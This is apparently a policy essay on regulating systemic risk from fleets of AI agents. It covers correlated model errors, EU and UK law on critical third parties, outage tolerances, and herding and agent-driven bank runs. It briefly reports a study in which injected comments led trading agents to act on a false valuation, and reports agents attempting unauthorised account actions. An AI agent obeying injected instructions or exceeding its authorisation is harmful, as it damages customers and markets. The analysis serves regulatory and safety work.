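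The public might well prefer the second arrangement, at least if half the fleet could cover for the rest. But no shop has a reason to switch to B, because it would get a slightly worse agent while most of the benefit went to others. Still, the example doesn't prove that a supervisor should force firms to diversify. Doing so would do more harm than good if losing half the agents were nearly as harmful as losing them all.

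### A floor that more agents do not lower

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that firms underspend on prevention. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, though the views are their own. They start with a single agent and break down its expected harm the way banks break down the expected loss on a loan, as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its reach.

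The probability of a harmful action grows with every step an agent takes before anybody checks on it. If the chance at each step is h and there are T steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. In one simulation, an agent takes 12 steps with a risk of 0.4% at each, so the total risk is about 5%. An attack raises the risk to 18% per step and the total to about 91%. Severity is the size of the harm minus whatever somebody detects and repairs in time. Reach covers the accounts, records or systems that the action can affect.

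Probability, severity and reach tend to get worse together. An attacker who induces harmful actions may also suppress the alarms and obtain wider access. In the simulation, multiplying the three averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the actual average was $1,775. Attacks occurred in only 3% of all sessions but in 98% of the worst 1%. A regulator that approved the three factors separately could therefore underestimate the expected loss by about half, and the loss in the worst sessions by far more.

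Nagaraj and Lee then consider a fleet of agents. Each agent's harm has a private part, which is independent of the others, and a part that comes from a shock to something they share, such as a bad update to the model. They measure risk by "expected shortfall", the average harm in the worst few percent of cases. As the fleet grows, the private parts average out and the shared part does not. The average harm per agent in those worst cases approaches

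M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

where M is the harm that the shared shock does to each agent, p is the probability of the shock, 1 − τ is the share of cases that count as "worst", and μ is the average private harm. The formula holds as long as p is no larger than 1 − τ.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, a shock has a 3% probability and causes harm M = 1, while private harm is 0.15. Expected harm over all cases is 0.18. All the shocks fall within the worst 5% of cases, so three-fifths of those cases include a shock. Average harm in that 5% is therefore 0.6 from shocks plus 0.15 in private harm, or 0.75. In a simulation of up to 2,048 agents, this average settled at 0.752. Nagaraj and Lee call it a floor because adding agents doesn't reduce it.

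Having more agents still helps to some extent, even when they share a model. In another of their simulations, a single agent needed protection against $2,245 of losses. In a fleet of 256 agents, the figure fell to $153 per agent when faults were independent and $782 when the agents shared a model. The accompanying claim that a shared-model fleet gets essentially no benefit from diversification is stronger than those figures support, because the amount per agent still fell by about two-thirds, although it remained five times the amount for independent agents.

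Using different models may not remove the floor either. Even a fleet with no shared model can provably have one if agents rely more heavily on each other's behaviour in bad times. In the paper's example, agents pass on 10% of their peers' average harm in calm conditions and 60% under stress. Harm in the worst cases then averages 0.292, against 0.173 overall. Herding in markets is the case that most worries financial supervisors. The paper notes that the increase under stress is an assumption no experiment has tested. If that assumption holds, a rule requiring a mix of models would leave part of the problem untouched.

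All these numbers are illustrative. The authors chose plausible values without fitting them to any real deployment, and they ask readers to treat the results "as existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts". The floor follows almost directly from assuming a shared shock. The theorem is therefore good evidence that adding agents will not remove a common exposure, but it doesn't show how large that exposure is today.

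### Harm that no reserve can cover

Banks protect depositors from unexpected losses by holding capital, which is money from their owners that absorbs losses first. Much of macroprudential policy adjusts how much capital banks hold. Nagaraj and Lee find nothing that could serve the same purpose for AI agents.

Capital can absorb losses partly because both are measured in money. An agent can leak medical records, misdirect a payment and break a regulation in a single session, and there is no agreed rate for converting these harms into one another. A dollar of capital also offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises, but the protections around an agent, such as human review, permission limits and the ability to undo an action, are not interchangeable. Extra reviewers cannot restore a deleted database, and each one added helps less than the last. Lost money can also be replaced later, whereas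 nobody can recall data once a thief has copied it.

The argument holds for leaks and destructive actions. It is weaker for service outages, because spare capacity on a different model, or staff who can still do the work by hand, acts somewhat like a reserve. An agent supervisor could reasonably require such reserves for some harms, but it could not have one general reserve to adjust, like the Financial Policy Committee's countercyclical buffer for banks.

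Nagaraj and Lee use this to prove that when harm is irreversible, no budget for detection and reversal is large enough to meet a strict limit on the worst cases. Only prevention works, by which they mean putting the dangerous action out of the agent's reach. In their example, a firm will tolerate an average loss of $2,500 in the worst 1% of sessions, but irreversible transfers of at least $50,000 occur in about 0.6% of sessions. Those transfers alone guarantee an average loss of about $29,700 in the worst 1%, however much the firm spends on reviewing and undoing other actions.

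The argument that prevention is the only remedy depends on assumption A3, that review cannot stop the irreversible action before it takes effect. If review stops some share of these actions, the remaining harm shrinks in proportion and prevention is no longer the only remedy. On the simulated average of about $148,000, review would have to stop more than 98% of the transfers to meet the limit. This is demanding, but not obviously impossible for a bank that holds every large payment until a person approves it. Some arrangements of this kind would count as prevention under the paper's definition, which includes sending an irreversible action down a separate, non-agent route with its own authorisation.

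Part of the dispute is about where review ends and prevention begins. The paper accepts that A3 is not a universal law and has to be defended for each system. A statute could treat irreversible harm as a matter for prevention where nobody has a real chance to stop the action first. It shouldn't declare that monitoring is useless against irreversible harm in general.

They find a second, fleet-level remedy, which is to reduce the share of agents exposed to the common shock. In their formula, halving that share does exactly as much good as halving the dangerous ability. A firm can decide what its own agents are able to do, but nobody currently decides how many agents across the economy share the exposure.

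### Do different models fail differently?

Splitting orders between models A and B can protect the shops in the example only if different models fail independently. The evidence so far is discouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

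Models that shared a developer or an architecture made more of the same errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found a similar trend using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Diversifying among the models that firms most want to use may therefore offer the least protection against shared errors.

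A plausible cause is that models learn from much of the same human material. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models made trading decisions based on a colour-labelled signal. When the experimenters made red stand for good news and green for bad, about a quarter of all decisions became outright errors, although the stated probabilities had not changed. The experimenters think the models had absorbed a human colour convention. Buying a second model from another company would not help much if it had absorbed the same convention.

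Shared wrong answers on a test don't show that agents will fail on the same day. A leaderboard tests every model on the same questions, while working agents mostly deal with different documents and customers. Their shared weaknesses become dangerous when many of them receive the same input, such as a news story, a software update or an attacker's message. The studies also tested models available by 2025, and today's models make fewer mistakes. This would make a shared failure less likely, but it would not make the remaining mistakes any more independent.

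Even moderate correlation would undermine the calculation that favours the shops. If the daily failures of models A and B had a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), both would fail on about one day in 300, compared with one in 8,300 if they were independent. A supervisor that only counted suppliers would miss this difference, because there are two suppliers in both cases.

### What European digital law counts as systemic

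Two EU laws already use the phrase "systemic risk" for digital technology, which raises the question of whether either would cover the fleet of 10,000 agents.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale down the value chain, from the model to the products built on it.

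The last condition describes a common exposure fairly well. But suppose the shops' agents all run on a cheap model that is two generations old. A fault in it could stop every order in the country, yet it would not be a systemic risk under Article 3(65), because it has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. It might still not qualify if the shops moved to the newest model and that model had the same fault. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh consider three readings of the word "specific" and conclude, with some regret, that the prevailing one requires a risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in lesser ones, which excludes a risk that is equally high in both.

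Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess four groups of systemic risk, a term it does not define. The groups are illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being. The shops' agents would fall outside Article 34 as well, unless they were part of a very large platform. Even then, a stock shortage does not fit well into any of the four groups.

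Hacker and colleagues prefer the Digital Services Act. It doesn't require an effect on the market, and it covers an old platform for as long as the platform has enough users. Under the AI Act, a model can stop counting as one of the most advanced because a better one appears, even though its risks and users stay the same. These are advantages, but Article 34 of the Digital Services Act still requires each company to assess its own service. If ten platforms relied on the same faulty model, each could submit an honest assessment, and that would not legally oblige anyone to combine them.

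Hacker and colleagues propose replacing both definitions with four criteria for a systemic risk: the scale and scope of the damage; collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms; potentially irreversible harm; and complexity, especially connections through which failures can spread unpredictably. They also distinguish four levels at which such risks arise. A widely used model may fail everywhere at once, or several models may fail together. AI may form feedback loops with a large platform, as when a recommendation system amplifies harmful output. AI may also be embedded in an institution such as a police force, where biased predictions can become entrenched.

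The shared fault in the 10,000 agents belongs to the first level, and the correlated errors of rival models belong to the second. The second criterion matters most for a stability mandate, because it separates one day on which all 10,000 agents fail from a hundred days with 100 failures each. The full list is less useful as a statutory test. The paper never specifies how many of the criteria a risk has to meet, and it concludes from them that large-scale discrimination, false statements by AI systems, and AI's effects on climate and the environment can all be systemic risks. Each conclusion may be right for a general law on AI, but a supervisor responsible for all three as well as for failing agents would have an enormous job.

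Their main criticism of the AI Act is more convincing. They argue that the Act ties systemic risk to the advanced capabilities of single models, contradicting decades of research in fields such as finance, where the term refers to how the parts of a system interact. In Borio's terms, the Act uses a macroprudential word for a largely microprudential test. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act partly addresses this by listing speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk. But the four risks it specifies are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Ordinary faults in widely shared models are not on that list.

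The Act's focus on developers is defensible because a developer can test, repair or withdraw a model, whereas no company controls what thousands of other companies' agents do together. A developer's repair to a shared model can also reach everyone who depends on it. A threshold based on training compute gives developers a clear line they can check before release. Starting with the most capable models is also reasonable if the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, grow with capability. Hacker and colleagues themselves accept that a legislature may use thresholds to spare small companies, provide clarity and concentrate enforcement where it is most needed.

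These are good reasons for placing duties on the developers of advanced models, but not for defining the harm by how advanced the model is. Hacker and colleagues recommend that the Act separate the two, and Crockett's distinction between objectives and instruments supports the same separation. A stability mandate for agents could define the harm in one clause to cover simultaneous failure, whatever model caused it, and list the companies that must test and report in a later clause.

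The drawback of this separation is that a supervisor with a broad purpose and a short list of regulated companies might discover a dangerous fault in an old, widely used model and have no power to order its developer to act. The legislature would have to let the supervisor add companies to the list when enough agents came to depend on them, much as the UK Treasury can designate critical third parties in finance.

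## Service outages and the duty to keep critical functions running

Service outages are easier to write into a statute than the other harms an agent supervisor might exist to prevent. Financial regulators already have a method for keeping services running that works much the same way whether the cause is a software bug, a flood or an attack. A drafter could borrow most of this method, though it fits less well when agents keep running and do the wrong thing.

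### How a bank prepares for disruption

Operational resilience is the ability of a firm or a whole sector to prevent, adapt to, recover from and learn from disruption. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) describes the UK rules, which took effect in March 2022 and cover banks, insurers and the operators of payment systems and exchanges. The rules amount to five successive steps, which can be illustrated by a bank whose customers send payments from their phones.

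The bank first identifies its important business services, the ones whose disruption could damage what the regulators protect, including financial stability. Sending a payment is one such service, and the phone app is only one way of providing it.

It then maps the staff, software, data and suppliers that the service depends on. It may discover that the app, the fraud checks and the call centre all run on one company's cloud.

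Once it has this map, the bank sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum disruption to the service that is acceptable in a severe but plausible event, usually expressed as a length of time. The tolerance is meant to protect other people as well as the bank. In the speech *Securing financial stability*, Mills, a Bank of England official, describes the aim as having a payment system recover before the market it serves becomes unstable.

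The bank then tests itself against severe but plausible scenarios, such as losing its main data centre on a payday, and pays for whatever it needs to stay within the tolerance. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to finish the mapping, testing and investment, according to ICSR's *Regulatory Timeline*.

The method assumes the disruption has already happened, so nobody has to estimate its probability. This is useful for AI agents because there is hardly any record of their failures on which to base an estimate. A statute could instruct the supervisor to assume failure, which would avoid the kind of dispute over assumed distress that the Financial Stability Oversight Council lost to MetLife.

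### Adding a tolerance for the whole system

Ten banks can each have a sensible recovery plan and still fail together if all ten plans rely on the same emergency contractor. The Bank of England lists shared contingency resources among the weaknesses that exist only at the system level. Payments create another such weakness, because banks fund the day's outgoing payments with incoming ones, and a bank that cannot send payments leaves others short. After an attack on an American technology supplier stopped several banks from sending payments, other banks had to draw on their reserves or borrow.

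The Financial Policy Committee has therefore set an impact tolerance of its own. It expects the financial system to be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due (the value date), even in severe but plausible scenarios. The largest banks and insurers, along with payment systems and exchanges, must take this into account when they set their own tolerances for payments. The Bank of England uses cyber stress tests to see whether firms could meet the deadline. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has worked on a similar concept for cyber incidents, which it calls a systemic impact tolerance objective.

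As of March 2024, the Committee had set a tolerance only for payments. More recently, the Bank of England has been working with industry on the narrower question of which minimum activities would have to continue or resume after a severe disruption. According to the Bank's November 2026 record, this work starts with retail and wholesale payments and the settlement of government bond trades.

By March 2024, no operational incident in UK finance had caused financial instability. In June 2018 a partial failure at Visa Europe stopped 5.2 million transactions from processing correctly. The Bank of England used its statutory powers to make Visa carry out an independent review's recommendations, but the financial system was never in danger. A mandate for agents that covered only the collapse of a system might therefore never apply to an outage. To cover outages, a drafter should name the critical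 functions, meaning services whose interruption would seriously harm people or the economy outside the firm that provides them.

### Britain's regime for suppliers

A bank can test its own plans, but it has little influence over a cloud company with thousands of customers. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon Web Services' Virginia data centres disrupted online services around the world for about 15 hours, affecting customers of Lloyds and other British banks. The cause was a fault in an automated system that helps other computers find one of Amazon's databases, not an attack.

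In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee cited later outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of how problems at one provider can affect many firms at once. It did not publish how long the outages lasted or how many firms they affected, which a supervisor would need to know to compare an outage with a tolerance. From 18 March 2027, UK financial firms will have to report their important suppliers in a common format, so regulators should at least be able to see which firms depend on which suppliers.

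The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, Section 18* (2023) allows the Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". In deciding this, the Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on the services, and how many and what types of financial firms use them. It must also consult the regulators and give the supplier a chance to object.

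The word "confidence" widens the test considerably, because the Treasury can act on the prospect of a public panic without showing that the system would stop working. The Bank of England thinks loss of confidence is the most likely way for an operational failure to cause financial instability, so including it makes sense for banks, where a panic can itself bring a firm down. It makes less sense for AI agents, since people might lose confidence in them for good reasons, and a supervisor shouldn't have a duty to restore that confidence.

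Designation brings a company under three regulators: the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), a joint statement by all three, explains the company's duties. Six general rules include requirements to act with integrity, manage risks effectively and be open with regulators. More detailed requirements cover matters such as supply chains, cyber security, changes to systems, mapping and the ending of services. The company must also assess itself, test against scenarios, rehearse its response to an incident, and report serious incidents in stages. Most of these duties apply only to its "systemic" services, those whose disruption could meet the statutory test. A fault in Virginia can affect a bank in London, and the duties apply wherever the company provides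 those services from.

The regulators can direct a critical third party to do, or stop doing, anything, as long as the direction advances their objectives. If a company breaks the rules, they can criticise it publicly or ban it from serving financial firms. But they may impose the ban only if it will not threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. The Treasury designated the company because disruption to its services might do that, so the harshest penalty is hardest to use against the most important suppliers. The Act also lets the regulators bar the company from taking on new financial customers, which is a more realistic threat.

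The regime took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury designated no companies under it until July 2026, when it named the European or British arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the total rose to nine in November with the addition of BlackRock, Bloomberg, and Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which provide technology to financial firms. Microsoft and Google also develop AI models, but none of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told Parliament in April that the Treasury could designate an AI provider whose failure would pose risks to financial stability.

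In November, the Financial Policy Committee judged that the regime would only partially address some risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It did not list the gaps, but its record suggests one. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, keep improving. If fifty banks ran the same open-weight model on their own computers, a flaw in it could affect all fifty, and the Treasury would have no supplier to designate. The regime, like the Committee, is also limited to finance, so a model provider could be indispensable to every hospital in the country and still fall outside it.

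### The European version

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, sets out its criteria for designating providers in more detail than the British law does. Under Article 31, the European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets consider how a large-scale failure of the provider would affect financial services, given the number of firms that use it and the value of their assets. They also consider how important those firms are, how much their critical functions rely on the provider, and how easily they could replace it.

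The British statute doesn't mention how easily a service can be replaced, although the Treasury could take this into account. A statute for AI agents should mention it explicitly. A model used by ten thousand agents that can't switch to another may be a greater concern than one used by a million agents that can switch within minutes.

In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 providers. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of them, including the big cloud companies, the London Stock Exchange Group, IBM, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. The total was still 19 after Britain made its first designations in July 2026, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

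One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each provider. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. A provider that withholds information or obstructs an inspection risks a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. But the overseer cannot order a provider to follow a recommendation. The provider has 60 days to accept it or explain why not. If the risk remains, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service.

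British regulators can give the supplier an order directly, whereas their European counterparts ultimately have to work through its customers. The British approach looks better suited to agents, because telling thousands of hospitals and shops to stop using a model would be slow and would cause the outage the supervisor wanted to avoid. Several companies are on both lists, and the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* notes that the UK and EU authorities have an agreement to cooperate on oversight. An agent supervisor would need similar agreements from the start, because many of the companies it dealt with would be abroad.

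### An eight-hour failure at a model provider

Suppose hospitals, payment firms and shops all use agents built on one company's model, and the model is unavailable from 08:00 to 16:00. The figures below are invented, but this outage is only about half as long as Amazon's.

| Agents' task | Impact tolerance | Result with no fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital: reading test results and alerting doctors to dangerous ones | 30 minutes | Breach at 08:30 |
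| Payment firm: checking payments for fraud before release | End of the day, when the payment system closes at 18:00 | 60,000 payments miss the deadline |
| Shop: ordering stock by 20:00 for the next morning | Two days | No breach; orders go out that evening |

The number of payments the firm processes late depends on when an outage happens and how fast the backlog can be cleared, so a limit in hours alone is not enough. The firm normally checks 10,000 payments an hour between 08:00 and 18:00, or 100,000 a day. When the model comes back at 16:00, 80,000 payments are waiting and another 20,000 will arrive before closing. If the agents can work at twice their normal rate, they will clear 40,000 in the two hours left, and 60,000 will be late. To prevent this, staff or simpler software would have had to check 7,500 payments an hour throughout the outage, three-quarters of the normal rate. An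 outage of the same length from 18:00 to 02:00 would not have made any payments late.

At 16:00, other payment firms also try to catch up at double speed, and the provider may not have enough computing power for all of them. If it can offer each firm only one and a half times its normal rate, a firm of this size clears 30,000 payments and leaves 70,000. Each firm's own test could have shown a manageable backlog because the firm assumed that it would be the only one catching up.

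No supplier can credibly promise never to be down for half an hour, so the hospital needs its own fallback rather than wait for the provider. Suppose 200 results arrive every hour and staff can read 100. If they read the results in order of arrival, any that arrive after 08:30 wait too long. But if only 80 results an hour come from emergency and intensive care patients, and the laboratory labels them, staff can read those first and keep up all day. This applies the Bank of England's search for minimum activities to a ward. The remaining results will be late, so the hospital has to decide in advance which delays it can accept.

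The statute would therefore do better to attach tolerances to critical functions than to set one recovery time for model providers. The supervisor would work out from those tolerances what each supplier and user must be able to do. A single limit of five hours would be just short enough for the payment firm to catch up at double speed without a fallback, but it would be too long to help the hospital and unnecessary for the shop.

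Someone also has to decide which customers reconnect first at 16:00. Without instructions, the provider might reconnect its largest customers first, and a chain of shops could easily be a larger customer than a hospital. A British regulator could direct a critical third party to restore payment firms first, but it couldn't put a hospital ahead of them for the patients' sake. Only a supervisor responsible for critical functions in every sector could set the whole order.

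### Agents that run and do harm

Now suppose the model never goes down, but the payment firm's agents begin sending 1% of payments to the wrong accounts. After eight hours, they have misdirected 800 payments. Many customers would have preferred the outage, yet the provider's records show uninterrupted service.

Continuity rules can cover this on paper, because the British regulators' definition of disruption includes "a service not performing as intended as a whole or in part". But it is hard to know what was intended and when the agent departed from it. Because the agent chooses its own method, there may be no description of correct behaviour to compare its actions with. Reed and colleagues also point to "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate. Drift has no obvious starting time, so a four-hour tolerance could expire before anybody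 noticed the drift.

For such failures, a tolerance could count wrong actions as well as hours. QA Financial reported in 2024 that Sasha Mills of the Bank of England had made a similar suggestion about ordinary outages, telling financial firms that a time metric was necessary but that others might be useful too.

A quick recovery can also do damage. In 2022 the Bank of England ran a stress test in which the data behind retail payments had become unreliable. Afterwards the Financial Policy Committee kept its end-of-day tolerance but accepted that meeting the deadline could sometimes harm financial stability more than missing it, for example when data is corrupted. If a bank doesn't know which instructions are genuine, paying them all on time spreads the error. The owner of an agent that has been making subtle mistakes for a week faces much the same problem, and a statute that rewarded only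 speed would encourage the owner to restore service before finding the mistakes.

### Backups that fail too

A fallback is of little use if it can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. The hospital might keep a second vendor's agent in reserve and discover during an outage that both vendors use the same model. The British rules for critical third parties come close to addressing this problem with the term "key nth party provider", which means a company further down the supply chain that is essential to the service. For agents, tracing the supply chain would have to extend to the model and the data centre. Most hospitals could not do this themselves, because vendors may not disclose which model they use, so the supervisor would need the power to ask vendors for this information.

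Even a fully separate backup can be too small. If one model handles 60% of the agents' work and another handles 40%, the second would have to handle two and a half times its usual load as soon as the first failed. A hospital that tested its backup on a quiet afternoon would find that it worked, because the first model's other users would not be switching over at the same time.

Alternatives help when they have spare capacity. In November 2023, a cyberattack on the American arm of the Chinese bank ICBC disrupted part of the market in US government debt. The Bank of England says the damage was limited because the market offered several other ways to trade. A supervisor of AI agents could test whether backups have enough spare capacity by having many users switch to them on the same day, which no single user can arrange.

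### When switching off is the safe choice

Continuity rules can also conflict with safety. Suppose the provider learns at 08:00 that its model has started approving payments it should block, and that the repair will take eight hours. Switching the model off would cause the outage shown in the table, while leaving it on would keep every service within its time limit but let the bad payments continue. A provider that faces penalties for downtime and uncertain liability for bad payments has a reason to leave the model on.

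The 2023 Act partly addresses this. When a regulator directs a critical third party to reduce a threat to the stability or integrity of the financial system, the company is immune from claims for damages over what it does in accordance with the direction, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. The immunity doesn't cover a company that switches off its model on its own initiative, so a cautious provider might wait for an order and lose the hours in which switching off would do the most good.

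A statute for agents could say that a shutdown to prevent more serious harm does not count as a breach of the tolerance if the provider tells the supervisor immediately and can justify the decision later. Providers would have an incentive to describe ordinary failures as safety measures, so the supervisor would need access to the evidence. The exemption should also cover only the functions that the fault affects. If only the payment checks have gone wrong, and the provider can separate them from the hospital's alerts, it has no reason to cut off the alerts.

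A provider often can't stop agents from making bad payments while keeping a hospital's agents running, because both run on the same model. Whether it can safely switch the model off depends largely on the hospital. An eight-hour shutdown is disruptive but manageable if staff can read the urgent results by hand. Otherwise, stopping the payments puts patients at risk, and exempting the provider from the outage tolerance doesn't reduce that risk. The supervisor should therefore include a deliberate shutdown among the severe but plausible events that users of agents in critical functions must test for.

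## Economic shocks caused by agents acting together

If thousands of agents sell shares, withdraw savings or order inventory at the same moment, they can damage the economy even when there is no outage and each agent does what its owner wants. A legislature could name this harm in a mandate. But "economic risk from AI" covers at least three different problems, and officials often discuss all of them in one speech.

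### Three problems with one name

In the US Federal Reserve's survey for its November 2026 stability report, some 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), they worried about cyberattacks, complex AI financing, and an AI earnings slowdown that could lower stock prices. Few of these worries are about how AI agents trade or make payments.

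Damage from agents' combined trades, transfers or prices is a problem of conduct, which is separate from the investment risk that lenders and shareholders may have paid too much for AI companies and data centres. In the speech *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Federal Reserve governor Cook (2026) put announced data-centre plans at more than $1.5 trillion. Companies had carried out only a small part of these plans and were increasingly borrowing to pay for the rest. Cook thought a long borrowing boom could eventually threaten stability, though leverage would probably stay below its peak before the 2007–08 crisis. Breeden said in June that Britain's Financial Policy Committee had judged in April that a fall in AI-related asset prices could matter more for stability as debt financing grew.

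In September, *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, saw no material effect of AI on the labour market yet but wanted governments and businesses to prepare. Cook warned that job losses could come before new jobs do.

These problems need different remedies. A supervisor that could pause agents for an hour might interrupt a wave of selling. But a pause would not get a data-centre loan repaid, and it would save jobs only if it became a permanent ban on useful work. Central banks and financial regulators already watch for bad loans and falling share prices. Governments use taxes and benefits to support people who lose their jobs, and some central banks, including the Federal Reserve, also have employment as a goal.

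On 16 November, Barr gave a speech in Milan, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), that described dangers including herd-like trading, faster bank runs, and algorithms that collude or manipulate markets. It was Barr's fourth speech entirely about AI in a year.

### Do AI traders follow the herd?

Economists often use "herding" narrowly, to mean traders who ignore their own information and copy others. To test whether AI agents do this, Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, reran a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino with language models in place of people. In the original experiment, 32 finance professionals in London, in groups of eight, traded an asset that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a private hint that was right 70% of the time and could see the earlier trades and the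 current price.

In one version, the price fully reflected the earlier trades, so in theory traders should always have followed their own hints. The professionals did so in 46% of their decisions and the AI agents in 61%. In another version, the price responded less to trades because there might have been no news about the asset, and the figures were 51% and 97%. Across both versions, the professionals disregarded their own hints in about 20% of their decisions and the AI agents in 0–9%. When the AI agents did disregard a hint, they traded against the crowd.

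Cook cited the study as a sign that AI could lead to fewer price bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) similarly found that AI traders relied more on an asset's underlying value than people did and produced no large bubbles.

But some of the agents' independence came from a mistake. In one round, after four consecutive sales had cut the price from 50 to 15.52, an agent with a bad hint decided to buy. It reasoned that the asset still had a 30% chance of being worth 100, and so an expected value of 30. This ignored what the other traders' sales had revealed. If the price correctly reflected their information, one more bad hint would lower the expected value to about 7. A trading firm would want to correct this mistake, and after Hansen and Lee told the agents when copying would be profitable, some began to copy, though reluctantly.

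Barr's concern also differs from the one Hansen and Lee tested. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr was concerned about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data and react to the same new information. Such traders can all sell at once without copying each other. In the experiment, each agent had its own hint, and Hansen and Lee explicitly left the effects of similar models for others to study.

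In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The rest of each decision was more alike among the more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. The evidence is weaker than the statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models. Still, the result fits the earlier findings that capable models make similar mistakes on tests.

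They then simulated a market in an asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one model. The larger the share of AI traders, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Acting alike helped here because the agents were all correct. Aggressive trading also helped. The model that traded most aggressively on a mispricing left an average pricing error of about 1.3, compared with about 2.1 for the most cautious model.

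Next, every AI trader received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AIs, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with only random traders. Just 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in the simulation, pushed the price toward the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

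This was a harsh test. The comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so Ross and colleagues were partly measuring obedience. Real market commentary is also seldom unanimous, although an attacker could try to make it so. Together, the experiments suggest that AI traders copy one another less than people do but are prone to making the same error when they read the same thing, so a regulator who looked only for copying would miss these shared errors.

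A crowd of such agents may contain far fewer independent opinions than it has members. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

For now the exposure seems limited. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank of England is preparing for greater exposure through *Project Logos* (2026), which it runs with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts language-model agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market, and Breeden hopes to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The project could also test whether writing public policy goals into the agents' objectives helps.

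### Deposits that leave within minutes

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once. Until now, customers had to hear bad news, decide to leave and transfer their money themselves. *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reported a warning from Barr, a Federal Reserve official, that agents could immediately spot a difference in interest rates or a sign of market trouble and move the money on their own, so that a run would take only minutes.

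Suppose a bank has £10 billion in deposits and £2 billion in cash. If worried customers withdraw £100 million an hour, the bank has 20 hours to borrow from the central bank or reassure them. But if 300,000 customers with £10,000 each let AI agents manage their accounts, and those agents all react to the same alert, they could try to withdraw £3 billion within minutes. The bank would then run out of cash before its managers can meet.

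Agents could cause a bank run without anyone panicking. An agent told to find the best rate might empty an account because a rival bank pays a quarter of a percentage point more. Deposit insurance calms frightened people by guaranteeing their money, but it gives an agent no reason to ignore a better rate. False news could also start a run. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, that a viral deepfake could do so.

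Barr called for safeguards such as verifying a customer's consent to specific actions and putting technical limits on what agents can do. Large banks had already found agents attempting unauthorised actions in retail accounts, which consent checks should help prevent. These checks would help less in a run by legitimate agents, since their owners may well have agreed to the transfers in advance. Requiring fresh consent for each large transfer would at least slow the run, because owners would have to read and approve each request.

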